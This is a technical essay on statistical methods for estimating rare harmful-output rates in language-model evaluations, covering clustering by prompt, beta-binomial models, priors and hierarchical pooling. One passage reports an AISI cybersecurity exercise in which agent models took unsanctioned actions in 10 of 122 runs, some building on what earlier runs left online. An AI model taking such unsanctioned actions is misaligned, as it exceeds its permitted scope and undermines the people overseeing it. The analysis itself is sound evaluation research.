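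A cluster bootstrap avoids the negative lower end. It draws 40 prompts from the original 40 with replacement, keeps all 25 responses to each, computes the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those rates runs from 0% to 1.7%. But the true rate cannot be 0%, because the evaluator has already observed harm. The lower end is 0% because about 13% of resamples, or $(38/40)^{40}$, miss both prompts that produced harm. The worst prompt is missing from 36% of resamples, and any harm in those comes from a prompt with a single harmful response. The bootstrap can only reuse the rates observed for these 40 prompts, and only two of those are above zero.

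Leaving out the worst prompt lowers the estimate to 0.1%. Leaving out the other affected prompt lowers it only to 0.51%, and leaving out any one clean prompt raises it to 0.62%.

### The chance of a clean result

The design effect is a statement about variance. To find how often a model with a given harm rate would pass with no harmful outputs, an analyst needs a distribution for the rates of individual prompts. The beta-binomial model uses a Beta distribution with mean $\mu$ and a concentration $d$:

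$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(d\mu,\ d(1-\mu)\bigr), \qquad y_i \sim \text{Binomial}(m, \theta_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the number of harmful responses to prompt $i$. A large $d$ keeps every prompt's rate close to $\mu$. A small $d$ puts most prompts near zero and a few much higher. The variance of this Beta distribution is $\mu(1-\mu)/(1+d)$, so $\rho = 1/(1+d)$, and the example's $\rho$ of 0.14 corresponds to a $d$ of about 6.2.

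Averaging over the possible values of $\theta_i$ gives the probability that all $m$ responses to a prompt are harmless:

$$P(y_i = 0) = \prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{d(1-\mu)+j}{d+j}$$

The factors rise towards 1 because each harmless response is evidence that the prompt is safe. At an average rate of 0.5%, the first response has a 99.5% probability of being harmless, and after 24 harmless responses the next has a 99.9% probability. All 25 responses to a prompt are harmless with probability 94.9%, compared with 88.2% if responses were independent. Raising these probabilities to the 40th power gives the chance of seeing no harmful responses across all 40 prompts, which is about 12% with clustering and 0.7% without.

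| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Chance of no harm in 1,000 responses at a true rate of 0.5% | One-sided 95% upper bound after no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.30% |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 455 | 3.9% | 0.46% |
| 0.138 | 4.3 | 232 | 12% | 0.71% |
| 0.3 | 8.2 | 122 | 29% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 77 | 47% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 82% | 7.2% |

When 12% of evaluations contain no harmful outputs, normal intervals with clustered standard errors and cluster-bootstrap intervals both shrink to the single point 0 in those evaluations, so neither can cover a true rate above 0 more than 88% of the time.

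Kaur states the results on how much a clean benchmark can establish only for "approximately independent trials", and clustering weakens them considerably. A clean result on 1,000 independent responses cuts the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate about 150-fold. A clean result on 40 prompts with 25 responses each, at a $\rho$ of 0.14, cuts them about eightfold.

Putting the effective sample of 232 into the binomial formula would be simpler, but it gives a 31% chance of a clean result instead of 12%. The results differ because much of the estimate's variance comes from occasional evaluations with many harmful outputs, which reveal little about how often an evaluation has none. The chance of a clean result also depends on the Beta shape. If 3.5% of prompts yield harm 14% of the time and all others never do, the average rate is still 0.5% and $\rho$ is still 0.14, but the chance of a clean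 result rises to 25%.

For a given average rate of harm, a sample with no harmful responses is least likely when every prompt has the same rate, and most likely when each prompt yields harm either always or never. In the second case, the 25 responses to a prompt give no more information than one, so the bound comes from 40 harmless observations. Therefore, 1,000 harmless responses to 40 randomly drawn prompts support an upper bound of 7.2% on the rate for new prompts, with no assumption about how the rates vary. If every prompt has the same rate, the upper bound is 0.30%. Any bound between these two depends on what the analyst assumes about how prompts differ.

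### How well can two prompts measure ρ?

Small changes in how the harmful responses are spread across prompts can change the estimate of $\rho$ a lot. If all six had come from one prompt, the estimate would have been 0.21. Three from each of two prompts would have given 0.08, and one from each of six prompts would have given about zero. Leaving the worst prompt out of the actual data makes the model look safer, and it also makes the responses look independent, because only one harmful response remains and the estimate falls to exactly 0.

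The beta-binomial likelihood can give a rough interval for $\rho$. For each value of $\rho$, we find the average rate that makes the 40 counts most probable, then keep the values of $\rho$ whose fit is not much worse than the best. The usual cutoff for 95% confidence gives a range from about 0.03 to about 0.8. Over that range, the design effect rises from under 2 to about 20, and the chance of a clean result at a true rate of 0.5% rises from about 2% to about 70%. Even this range is doubtful, because the cutoff is a large-sample approximation and only two prompts were affected.

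More responses to the same 40 prompts would help somewhat, because they would measure each prompt's rate more precisely and might reveal harmful outputs from prompts that have produced none so far. But $\rho$ describes how rates vary across a population of prompts, and only more prompts can show whether a prompt with a 20% rate is typical or unusual in that population. An analyst who can't get more prompts has to take a value of $\rho$ from another evaluation or average over a prior for it.

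Bowyer and colleagues tested the averaging approach in a simulation of clustered questions. For each simulated evaluation, they drew the overall success rate uniformly from 0 to 1 and the concentration $d$ from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, which has a mean of 1. They then drew a rate for each cluster from the Beta distribution above and used it as the probability that each simulated answer in the cluster was right. In small datasets, neither the plain normal interval nor the one with clustered standard errors had correct coverage. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which ignore the clusters, also had incorrect coverage.

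Only a credible interval from the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size they tried. To compute it, they drew many pairs of an overall rate and a concentration from the prior, weighted each pair by the beta-binomial probability of the observed counts, and resampled the pairs by those weights. The spread of the resampled rates gave the interval. They knew of no readily available method that is tailored to clustered data and doesn't use a prior.

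As in the simulation of independent questions, the design favored the credible interval and included few low rates. The clustering was also much stronger than in the harm example. Drawing the concentration from Gamma(1, 1) gives an average $\rho$ of about 0.6, and a value of 0.14 or lower, as in the example, occurs only 0.2% of the time. Clustered standard errors should also fail in small samples of harmful outputs, since they fail in the two-prompt example. The credible interval may not perform as well on harmful outputs as it did in the simulation, because with so few affected prompts the prior on $d$ would strongly influence the result.

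### Prompts that resemble one another

Different prompts can form clusters too. Suppose the evaluator had made the 40 prompts from ten templates, four from each. If the two affected prompts share a template, that template has 6 harmful responses in 100 and the other nine have none, so the standard error for new templates is 0.60 percentage points. If the affected prompts come from different templates, it is 0.50. If no responses are harmful, the bound that holds for any distribution shape rises from 7.2% to 26%, because there are only ten independent observations. Clustering by prompt would miss these effects because it treats the four prompts from each template as unrelated.

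Often nobody has recorded which prompts are related. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer this from the prompts' text. They convert each prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and measure how strongly the embeddings cluster. The measure is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for strong clusters. All 15 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks they examined scored between 0.61 and 0.90, including three parts of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

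Their model then merges the most similar prompts into groups and assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate. It treats the number of groups as unknown and gives more weight to groupings that make the observed results more probable. They tried it on four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool for probing the security of language models, with 25 runs on each of two small models. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, so 40 prompts would amount to between 7 and 31 independent ones. Average errors in predictions for held-out prompts were also 4% to 73% smaller with the grouping model.

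Many of the intervals from Llewellyn and colleagues are narrower than the plain normal ones, although one would expect fewer independent samples to widen them. For one model on one set of attacks, the plain interval for the success rate runs from 22% to 40%, while the interval from the clustered model runs from 24% to 28%. The clustered model averages the rates of the groups it found and includes the uncertainty in each, but it omits the variation from drawing new groups. Its interval therefore describes the fixed set of prompts better than it describes new ones. The clustered model also weights every group equally, regardless of how many prompts each contains, which changes the quantity being estimated as well as the interval.

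Similarly worded prompts can also have different rates of harmful output. In the 40-by-25 example, a group could contain one prompt with a 20% rate and three that never produce harmful output, and a model with one rate per group would estimate 5% for all four.

### Counts from two real evaluations

In the 2023 Claude 2 evaluation that Kaur examined, the testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged 4 of the prompts. With five responses per prompt, the design effect is $1+4\rho$, which rises from 1 to 5 as $\rho$ goes from 0 to 1. If each flagged prompt produced one bad response, $\rho$ is about zero and all 1,640 responses can be treated as independent. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 4 in 1,640 runs from 0.07% to 0.62%. If each flagged prompt produced five bad responses, $\rho$ is 1, the repeats add no information, and the interval is the one for 4 in 328 prompts, 0.33%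 to 3.09%. The number of bad responses was not reported, and it can change the upper end of the interval fivefold.

A more difficult case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models acting as agents, which work through a task in many steps. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs:

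| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the nine runs for Mythos 5.

The share of runs that went wrong is 10 in 122, or 8.2%, which a reader could easily confuse with the 0.16 actions per run (19 actions over 122 runs). Treating runs as independent trials with one common rate gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 4.0% to 14.6% for that share. But the models clearly differ, since Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten affected runs and only about a third of all runs. The 8.2% therefore depends on how often AISI ran each model. For Mythos 5 alone, the share is 20.9%, with an interval of 10.0% to 36.0%.

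Even that interval assumes that the 43 runs were independent, and some were not. AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity. Some agents found and used what an earlier run had left on the public internet. An action in one run could therefore make an action in a later run more likely, whereas in the beta-binomial model responses to a prompt agree only because they share a rate. A repeat of the exercise might produce a whole chain of affected runs or none. The published counts don't show which runs were linked, so an outside analyst can't group the runs or compute a design effect.

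## What do priors and additive smoothing contribute?

In Bowyer and colleagues' simulation of clustered questions, only a credible interval had the right coverage in small samples, and a credible interval needs a prior. When an evaluation finds few or no harmful responses, the prior can determine most of the result. An analyst can measure a Beta prior's contribution exactly, because the prior has the same effect as extra data.

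### Invented responses

After $r$ harmful responses in $n$, the posterior from a Beta(α, β) prior has the mean

$$\frac{\alpha + r}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

The posterior mean under a Beta(α, β) prior equals the share of harmful responses after adding α invented harmful responses and β invented harmless ones to the real data. Adding counts this way is called additive smoothing. The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), adds one response of each kind. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), adds half a response of each kind and favors rates near 0% and near 100%.

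Suppose a model gives no harmful responses in 100 independent ones. These are the results under four priors, with the Clopper-Pearson interval for comparison:

| Method | Mean | Lower end of 95% interval | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.98% | 0.025% | 3.59% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.50% | 0.0005% | 2.47% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.09% | Above 0, but below 10⁻¹⁶% | 0.89% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.50% | 0.013% | 1.84% |
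| Clopper-Pearson | 0% (observed share) | 0% | 3.62% |

The lower ends of the credible intervals come entirely from the priors. The probability of 100 harmless responses is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is highest at $p = 0$, so the data are no evidence against a rate of zero. But a central 95% interval always leaves 2.5% of the posterior probability below its lower end, and under these priors that puts the lower end above zero whatever the data. The 0.025% in the top row is therefore not evidence that the model sometimes produces harm. A one-sided interval avoids the problem, and under the flat prior it runs from 0 to 2.92%.

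The upper ends range from 0.89% to 3.59% on the same data. For a sample with no harmful responses, the upper end is roughly $g/(n+\beta)$, where $g$ is 3.7 if the prior adds one harmful response, 2.5 if it adds half of one and 1.0 if it adds a tenth. The upper ends stay far apart in larger samples with no harmful responses. With none in 1,000, they are 0.37% under Beta(1, 1) and 0.10% under Beta(0.1, 9.9), almost a factor of four apart. Observing harmful responses brings the upper ends closer together. With 6 in 1,000, the same two priors give 1.30% and 1.17%.

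Both Beta(0.1, 9.9) and Beta(1, 99) have a mean of 1%, so an analyst could describe either as a prior guess of 1%. Beta(1, 99) adds ten times as many invented responses, yet the upper end of its interval is twice as high. This is because Beta(0.1, 9.9) puts more than half its probability on rates below 1 in 10,000, while Beta(1, 99) puts only 1% there. A prior's mean and total count are therefore not enough to show what it assumes about rare harm.

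The Clopper-Pearson interval can also be described in terms of invented responses. Bowyer and colleagues describe it as the credible interval with the uniform prior removed. More exactly, its upper end comes from adding one harmful response and no harmless ones, and its lower end comes from adding one harmless response and no harmful ones. Each end uses the addition that pushes it outward, which is why the interval is wider than the one from the uniform prior.

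### A flat prior for every prompt

One flat prior on a common rate adds one harmful response to the 40-by-25 example, which raises the estimate from 0.6% to 0.7%. But the prompts clearly have different rates, so an analyst might reasonably give each prompt its own rate and its own flat prior, then average the 40 results. A prompt with $r_i$ harmful responses in 25 then has a posterior mean of $(1+r_i)/27$, and the average is

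$$\frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}\frac{1+r_i}{27} = \frac{40+6}{40\times 27} = \frac{46}{1080} = 4.26\%$$

The estimate is seven times the observed share because the 40 priors together added 40 harmful responses to the 6 real ones. Its 95% interval runs from about 3.1% to 5.4%. If the average rate over these prompts were 3.1%, fewer than one in ten million evaluations of 1,000 responses would find six or fewer harmful ones.

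| Prior | Invented harmful responses | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) on each prompt | 40 | 4.26% | 3.1% to 5.4% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) on each prompt | 20 | 2.50% | 1.6% to 3.4% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) on each prompt | 4 | 0.71% | 0.30% to 1.13% |
| Beta(0.025, 0.025) on each prompt | 1 | 0.70% | 0.23% to 1.17% |
| Beta(1, 1) on one common rate | 1 | 0.70% | 0.28% to 1.30% |

The intervals for the per-prompt priors are the posterior mean plus or minus 1.96 posterior standard deviations. Each end of the exact intervals would be higher by less than 0.1 percentage points, because the posteriors are slightly skewed.

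An analyst who gives each prompt a flat prior to express ignorance about its rate, and treats the prompts as independent, also expresses near-certainty that the average rate is close to one half. With 40 prompts, each rate spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average has a 95% prior interval of 41% to 59%, and the prior probability that it lies below 1% is about 1 in 10⁶⁴.

Averaging also narrows the interval around the wrong value. For a single clean prompt, the 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 13.2%, wide enough to include almost any plausible rate. The interval for 40 prompts is much narrower because independent errors partly cancel in an average. The prior's upward bias doesn't cancel, because it is the same for every prompt. With 400 prompts and the same mix of results, the estimate would still be 4.26% and the interval would shrink to 3.9% to 4.6%. Sampling more responses per prompt does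 reduce this bias. With $m$ responses per prompt, the harmful response invented by the prior contributes $1/(m+2)$ to the estimate, which is 3.7 percentage points at 25 responses, 0.4 at 250 and 0.1 at 1,000.

The counts are strong evidence against the uniform and Jeffreys priors. If rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a prompt would have a 1/26 chance of giving 25 harmless responses, so about 1.5 of the 40 prompts would have no harmful responses. The expected number under the Jeffreys prior is 4.5, and the actual number is 38. Beta(0.1, 9.9) predicts about 35, and its estimate of 0.71% is close to the observed share mainly because its mean happened to be a good guess.

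Another repair splits one harmful and one harmless response evenly among all 40 prompts, which gives each prompt a Beta(0.025, 0.025) prior. This restores a sensible average, but the prior is odd for any single prompt because it puts about 70% of its probability on rates within one in a million of 0 or 100%.

### What two published methods do with per-prompt priors

*Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper by Kher and colleagues, gives each prompt an independent Beta prior and combines the posteriors into the same kinds of summary: an average, an extreme or a count of prompts past a threshold. For the count, each prompt's posterior gives the probability that the prompt is past the threshold. The count is then a sum of independent yes-or-no trials with different probabilities, and its distribution has an exact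 formula. The prompts are fixed, so the uncertainty comes only from the randomness of the model's text.

They applied the method to refusals by GPT-4o mini on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, a public test set. They chose a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior because they weakly expected the model to either nearly always refuse or nearly always answer a given request. With greedy decoding, the model refused 98 of the 100. With 50 random responses per request, the most probable number of requests with a refusal rate above 95% was 94, and at least one request had a very low refusal rate. The single greedy pass therefore missed some requests that the model would sometimes answer.

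The prior accounts for part of that difference. If the model had refused every request every time, the Jeffreys prior would give an expected count of only 97.7 after 50 responses per request and 69.5 after 10. Flat priors would give 92.7 and 43.1. Longjohn and colleagues describe the low counts after 10 responses as conservative, since ten refusals are too few to establish a refusal rate above 95%. In later work they counted requests directly, without a prior, from at least 100 stored responses each, and found 95 above the threshold. The finding that greedy decoding missed some requests therefore holds, but the gap is 3 requests rather than 4.

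The revised paper also tests five symmetric priors, from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1). The largest and smallest average errors in the estimated count differed by 65 requests out of 100 with two responses to each JailbreakBench request, and by 60 with five. The differences are this large because the prior strongly affects the result for each request. If the model refuses twice in two tries, the probability that its refusal rate exceeds 95% is 14% under Beta(1, 1) and 82% under Beta(0.1, 0.1). After five refusals in five tries, the probabilities are 26% and 89%.

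Longjohn and colleagues reported the average for a different task, in which a judge model compared GPT-4o mini's and GPT-4.1 nano's answers to 80 questions. They used flat priors because they had little idea which model the judge would prefer on each question. With 50 comparisons per question, the 95% interval for GPT-4o mini's average win probability was 51% to 53%. The prior shifts this average by less than 0.1 percentage points because the true average is close to the prior mean of 50%. The shift would matter more for refusals. If the model never answered a harmful request, averaging under the Jeffreys prior would still give an answer rate of 4.5% with 10 responses per request and 1.0% with 50.

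Estimates of the worst prompt's rate have the same problem. If all 1,000 responses in the 40-by-25 example had been harmless, flat priors would still give a posterior median of 14.5% for the highest of the 40 rates.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, use a uniform prior for every question and report the average, so their method reproduces the trap exactly. They designed it to replace Pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, for ranking models on small benchmarks. For right-or-wrong answers with $N$ attempts per question and an observed average of $a$, their estimate is

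$$\mu = \frac{1}{N+2} + \frac{N}{N+2}\,a$$

In the harm example, the estimate of 4.26% consists of 3.70 percentage points from the prior and 0.56 from the data. Hariri and colleagues prove that the formula never changes a ranking, because it is the same for every model. It does change the size of the differences. If a second model had an observed rate of 0.3%, half the first model's 0.6%, its estimate would be 3.98%, compared with 4.26% for the first, and a reader would see little improvement.

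The prior usually shifts accuracy estimates only slightly. A model with 60% accuracy over 80 attempts per problem gets an estimate of 59.8%. Hariri and colleagues ran 20 models up to 80 times on each problem from four mathematics competitions. For 11 of the models, they measured how many attempts per problem each method needed before its ranking matched the final one and stopped changing. On two of the competitions, their estimate needed about 44 and 27 attempts on average, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best version of Pass@k. On a third, the 2025 AIME, the ranking often failed to settle within 80 attempts. The final ranking was based on average accuracy, which favored their method, but their method also reached the true ranking fastest on simulated models with known success rates. However, the plain average produces identical rankings, so these results are evidence for averaging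 rather than for the prior.

They call the uniform prior a "conservative and reproducible starting point" and cite Bowyer and colleagues as evidence that it is well calibrated in small samples. That evidence is for one flat prior on one overall rate, so it doesn't apply to averaging the results from 40 flat priors.

Hariri and colleagues also derive a standard deviation for the plain average by multiplying the Bayesian one by $(N+2)/N$. In the harm example this gives 0.64 percentage points, so the interval around the observed 0.6% would run from −0.7% to 1.9%. The interval is now centered correctly, but most of its width still comes from the prior. The 38 clean prompts account for 85% of the posterior variance, although their responses did not vary. The standard deviation is almost three times the 0.23 points estimated earlier for these 40 prompts.

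They suggest extending the method to dialogue safety, with labels such as unsafe, borderline and safe. The uniform prior then adds one invented response per label to every prompt. Suppose a judge relabels the 1,000 responses with these three labels and finds 6 unsafe and none borderline. The estimated share that is unsafe or borderline becomes 86 in 1,120, or 7.7%. The estimate was 4.3% with two labels, so adding a label the judge never used nearly doubles it.

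### Adding a half to zero

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they compare two treatments and one group has no bad outcomes. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of a bad outcome in one group by the odds in the other, is then zero or undefined. A common fix, called a continuity correction, adds one half to each of the four counts (bad and good outcomes in each group).

The correction can create a difference between groups of different sizes. Suppose one model gives no harmful responses in 100 and another gives none in 500. The corrected odds are 0.5/100.5 and 0.5/500.5, so the first model appears five times as prone to harm, only because the same half response was added to a smaller sample. Separate Jeffreys priors on the two rates give nearly the same result, with posterior means of 0.50% and 0.10%. Adding counts in proportion to sample size would make the two estimates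 equal, but that assumes the models don't differ.

Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, made a smaller adjustment when they measured how often reference models answered each question correctly in ten tries. They replaced observed rates of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99% to avoid dividing by zero. For ten tries, this is like adding a tenth of a right answer and a tenth of a wrong one. In a ranking of capabilities, the adjustment mainly prevents one surprising answer from ruling out a whole range of ability. Applying the same floor to the 38 clean prompts in the harm example would raise the average from 0.6% to 1.55%.

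### Informative or weak priors?

A weak prior is easy to state and to apply uniformly across models, and it keeps an evaluator's favorable opinion of a model out of the result. Hariri and colleagues warn that people could choose priors selectively to exaggerate performance, and ask anyone who uses an informative prior to document it. But a flat prior is a poor description of rare harm, and choosing one because it seems neutral still affects the result.

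Informative priors let evaluators use relevant knowledge that they usually already have. Xiao and colleagues give the example of two models that each answer a different one of two questions correctly. The models' scores are equal, but if 90% of other models solve the first question and only 20% solve the second, the two results are different evidence about ability. The researchers' method first measures six OpenAI models on 50 questions, with ten attempts at each question. It then computes the probability that a new model falls in each of the seven gaps below, between and above those six. Each gap's prior probability is proportional to its width in overall success rate.

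With all 50 questions, the method placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. With 20 questions, each of the five test models had at least 65% probability in its most likely gap, and with ten or fewer the highest probability fell below 50%. These figures measure how concentrated the posterior is, and there was no independent true ranking to check the gaps against. A harm evaluation could use other models' results in a similar way, but only if the models have similar weaknesses, and a new attack might work on only one of them.

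Results from an earlier version of the same model are a more natural source for a prior. Hariri and colleagues tested this with eight simulated models that each answered 30 questions. They changed each model's success rates at random, as an update might, and used trials of the old versions as the prior for ranking the new ones. The old results improved the ranking when there were only a few trials of the new versions. But with a prior built from 16 old trials per question, they made the ranking worse as new trials accumulated.

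The danger is greater when harm is rare, because the new version's sample may contain no harmful responses even if that version is worse. Suppose the old version gave no harmful responses in 1,000, and the new version gives none in 100. Adding the old results to a flat prior at full weight lowers the upper end of the interval from 3.59% to 0.33%. If the update had actually raised the rate to 1%, a sample of 100 would still contain no harmful responses 37% of the time. The whole interval would be below 1% unless at least five of the 100 new responses were harmful, so it would miss the true rate in 99.7% of samples.

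If the analyst counts each old response as a tenth of a new one, the interval's upper end after a sample with no harmful responses is 1.82%, and the interval contains the 1% rate in 99.7% of samples. The right discount depends on how much the update changed the model's behavior, and the 100 new responses are too few to measure that change when harm is this rare.

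## What happens when a model pools groups or smooths a curve?

An analyst who borrows results from an old version of an AI model has to guess how much to discount them. A hierarchical model estimates the discount from the data by measuring how much groups of results differ. The more alike the groups look, the more each group's estimate draws on the others. The method works well when there are many groups and many events. When harm is rare, there are often few of either, and the analyst's prior then determines how much the estimates draw on each other.

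### Partial pooling step by step

Suppose the 40 prompts in the running example fall into four categories of harm, ten prompts to a category. A hierarchical logistic model gives prompt $i$ in category $j$ its own rate $p_{ij}$ and builds that rate from three parts:

$$y_{ij} \sim \text{Binomial}(25,\ p_{ij}), \qquad \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \mu + c_j + u_{ij}$$

$$c_j \sim \text{Normal}(0,\ \sigma_c), \qquad u_{ij} \sim \text{Normal}(0,\ \sigma_u)$$

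The left side of the logistic equation is the log-odds of harm, which can be any real number. The overall level is $\mu$, the category effect $c_j$ moves a whole category up or down, and the prompt effect $u_{ij}$ moves one prompt. The spreads $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_u$ set how much the category and prompt effects vary. A category one spread above average has 1.1 times the average odds of harm if $\sigma_c$ is 0.1, and 2.7 times if $\sigma_c$ is 1.

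To see the pooling, drop the prompt effect and treat the 250 responses in each category as independent. For a known $\mu$ and $\sigma_c$, the most probable log-odds $\eta_j$ of category $j$ solves

$$y_j - 250\,p_j = \frac{\eta_j - \mu}{\sigma_c^2}$$

The left side is the number of harmful responses observed minus the number expected. The right side is the distance from the overall level, multiplied by a penalty that grows as the spread $\sigma_c$ shrinks. The data pull the estimate towards the category's own share and the penalty pulls it towards the average, until the two balance. Near the average, the category's own data get a weight of roughly $h/(h+1/\sigma_c^2)$, where $h$ is the expected number of harmful responses. With 1.5 expected, the weight is 60% at a spread of 1 and 1.5% at a spread of 0.1. The number of harmless responses hardly affects this weight, so even a category with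 thousands of responses can have an estimate that comes almost entirely from the average.

The running example's 6 harmful responses could divide among the categories as 0, 0, 1 and 5. If the overall level is fixed at 0.6%, a spread of 1 gives estimates of 0.29%, 0.29%, 0.49% and 1.6%. A spread of 0.1 gives 0.59%, 0.59%, 0.60% and 0.62%.

### Four categories under two priors

In practice nobody knows the overall level or the spread, so the analyst gives each a prior and averages over both. The calculations below use a Normal(−5, 2) prior for the overall level, which puts 95% of its probability on rates between about 0.01% and 25%. For the spread they use a half-normal prior (a normal curve centered on zero with the negative half removed) at two scales, 0.1 and 1. The 0.1 comes from *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), AISI's framework for analyzing evaluations, and 1 is a common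 looser choice.

| Harmful responses in 250 | Separate (Clopper-Pearson) | Fully pooled | Partially pooled, spread prior of scale 0.1 | Partially pooled, spread prior of scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (two categories) | 0% to 1.46% | 0.22% to 1.30% | 0.22% to 1.2% | 0.007% to 0.96% |
| 1 | 0.01% to 2.21% | 0.22% to 1.30% | 0.22% to 1.2% | 0.04% to 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.65% to 4.61% | 0.22% to 1.30% | 0.23% to 1.2% | 0.4% to 3.3% |

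The interval for the category with 5 harmful responses changes most. Its upper end is 3.3% under the looser prior and 1.2% under the tighter one, so the tighter prior's interval excludes the observed 2.0%. If that category's true rate were 2% and the other three averaged 0.13%, the tighter prior's interval would contain the 2% in only about one in twenty repeats of the evaluation.

The clean categories gain some precision under the looser prior. The upper end of their intervals falls from 1.46% to 0.96% because most of the other results were also low. That gain is worth having if the categories resemble one another.

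These intervals still omit the prompt effect. In the running example, all five harmful responses came from one prompt, so the high count might reflect an unusual category or one unusual prompt in an ordinary category. A model with both effects splits the excess between them according to the priors on $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_u$. Testing more prompts in that category would help distinguish the two explanations, but collecting more responses to the same prompt would not.

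### Why the spread decides so much

A category with no harmful responses has no finite best estimate on the log-odds scale. The likelihood is highest at a rate of zero, which is minus infinity on this scale, so it keeps rising as the log-odds fall. With a flat prior on the log-odds, the posterior would not integrate to a finite total. Something other than the category's data has to stop the estimate from falling, and in a hierarchical model it is the assumption about how far the category is from the others. The lower end of the interval for such a category is therefore 0.22% under one prior and 0.007% under the other, a thirtyfold difference on the same counts.

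Four categories provide little information about the spread, so the data may do little to correct a poor prior on it. Even if an evaluator knew all four true log-odds exactly, a 95% confidence interval for the spread of the population they came from would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the standard deviation of those four values. With two categories, it would run from 0.45 to 32 times.

The log-odds here are far from known. Averaged over the prior for the overall level, the four counts are most probable at a spread near 1.8, where they are about ten times as probable as at a spread of zero. But they are at least half as probable as that at every spread from about 0.8 to 4. A category one spread above average has about twice the average odds of harm if the spread is 0.8, and 55 times the average odds if it is 4. Under the looser prior, the 95% range for the spread is about 0.03 to 2.2 before the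 data and 0.3 to 2.4 after. The tighter prior gives a spread above 0.4 less than one chance in 10,000, so tenfold evidence for a much larger spread barely changes the posterior.

### What hierarchical models changed in published evaluations

Luettgau and colleagues designed HiBayES for evaluations with little data and nested results (repeated answers within questions, questions within subjects, subjects within domains). They fit models like the one above, check that the sampling algorithm has converged, and compare models by how well each should predict new data. Their three case studies all measure capabilities rather than harm.

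In the opening case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated its success rate at 47% for coding, with a 95% interval of 44% to 49%, and 84% for reasoning, with an interval of 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues report that standard errors gave much narrower bars, but a bar of one standard error covers only about 68%. The ordinary 95% intervals for those scores and sample sizes are 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. With thousands of answers, the hierarchical model changed almost nothing in either domain. The data also outweighed the model's prior, since the two domains are 1.8 apart in log-odds and a spread of 0.1 would almost never produce such a gap.

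The overall score did change. The average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model estimates a different quantity, which counts each domain equally and so falls midway between the two domains' scores. An analyst could get it by averaging those scores.

The next case compared the same model with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Conventional t-tests found GPT-4o ahead on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading benchmark. The hierarchical intervals gave the same result. On DS-1000, they were 34% to 40% for the first model and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o. Luettgau and colleagues value the intervals for showing that the gap on BoolQ was smaller, but ordinary intervals would show this too.

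In the remaining case, which is closer to harm testing, four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for agents, with about ten attempts per task at each setting. On most tasks a model either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own rate, fitted these results better than a plain binomial one. A set of prompts in which some often yield harm and others hardly ever do shows the same pattern, so this is good support for giving harmful-output rates a distribution across prompts. But it provides little evidence about how well any method estimates the width of that distribution from two affected prompts.

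HiBayES needs different priors to estimate rates of rare harm. Its prior for the overall log-odds is centered on zero, which corresponds to a rate of 50%. Under that prior, after 6 harmful responses in 1,000, the most probable overall rate is about 0.8%, compared with the observed 0.6%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating from the priors before the analysis, which would reveal the problem because almost none of the simulated models would have a harm rate below 1%.

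Their test for equivalence is also risky in small samples. They count two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies wholly inside the other's. Suppose one model gives no harmful responses in 100 and another gives none in 1,000. With flat priors, the narrowest 95% intervals run from 0 to 2.9% and from 0 to 0.3%. Under this rule, the models would count as equivalent, although the first might give harmful responses at ten times the rate of the second.

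None of the three case studies could check coverage, because nobody knows the true rates of real models. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, used simulations to check it for a related hierarchical model, built at AISI to decide when an evaluation has sampled enough. When items differed moderately, intervals with a nominal level of 94% contained the true value about 80% of the time. Pilditch found the same shortfall under different model choices and attributes it to the small samples. He also warns that intervals may contain the true rate less often than claimed when that rate is close to 0% or 100%, because the model pulls estimates away from the boundary. As a precaution, when the estimated rate is below 1%, his software multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether sampling can stop. This makes the evaluator collect more data, but it does not correct the interval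 that the evaluator eventually reports.

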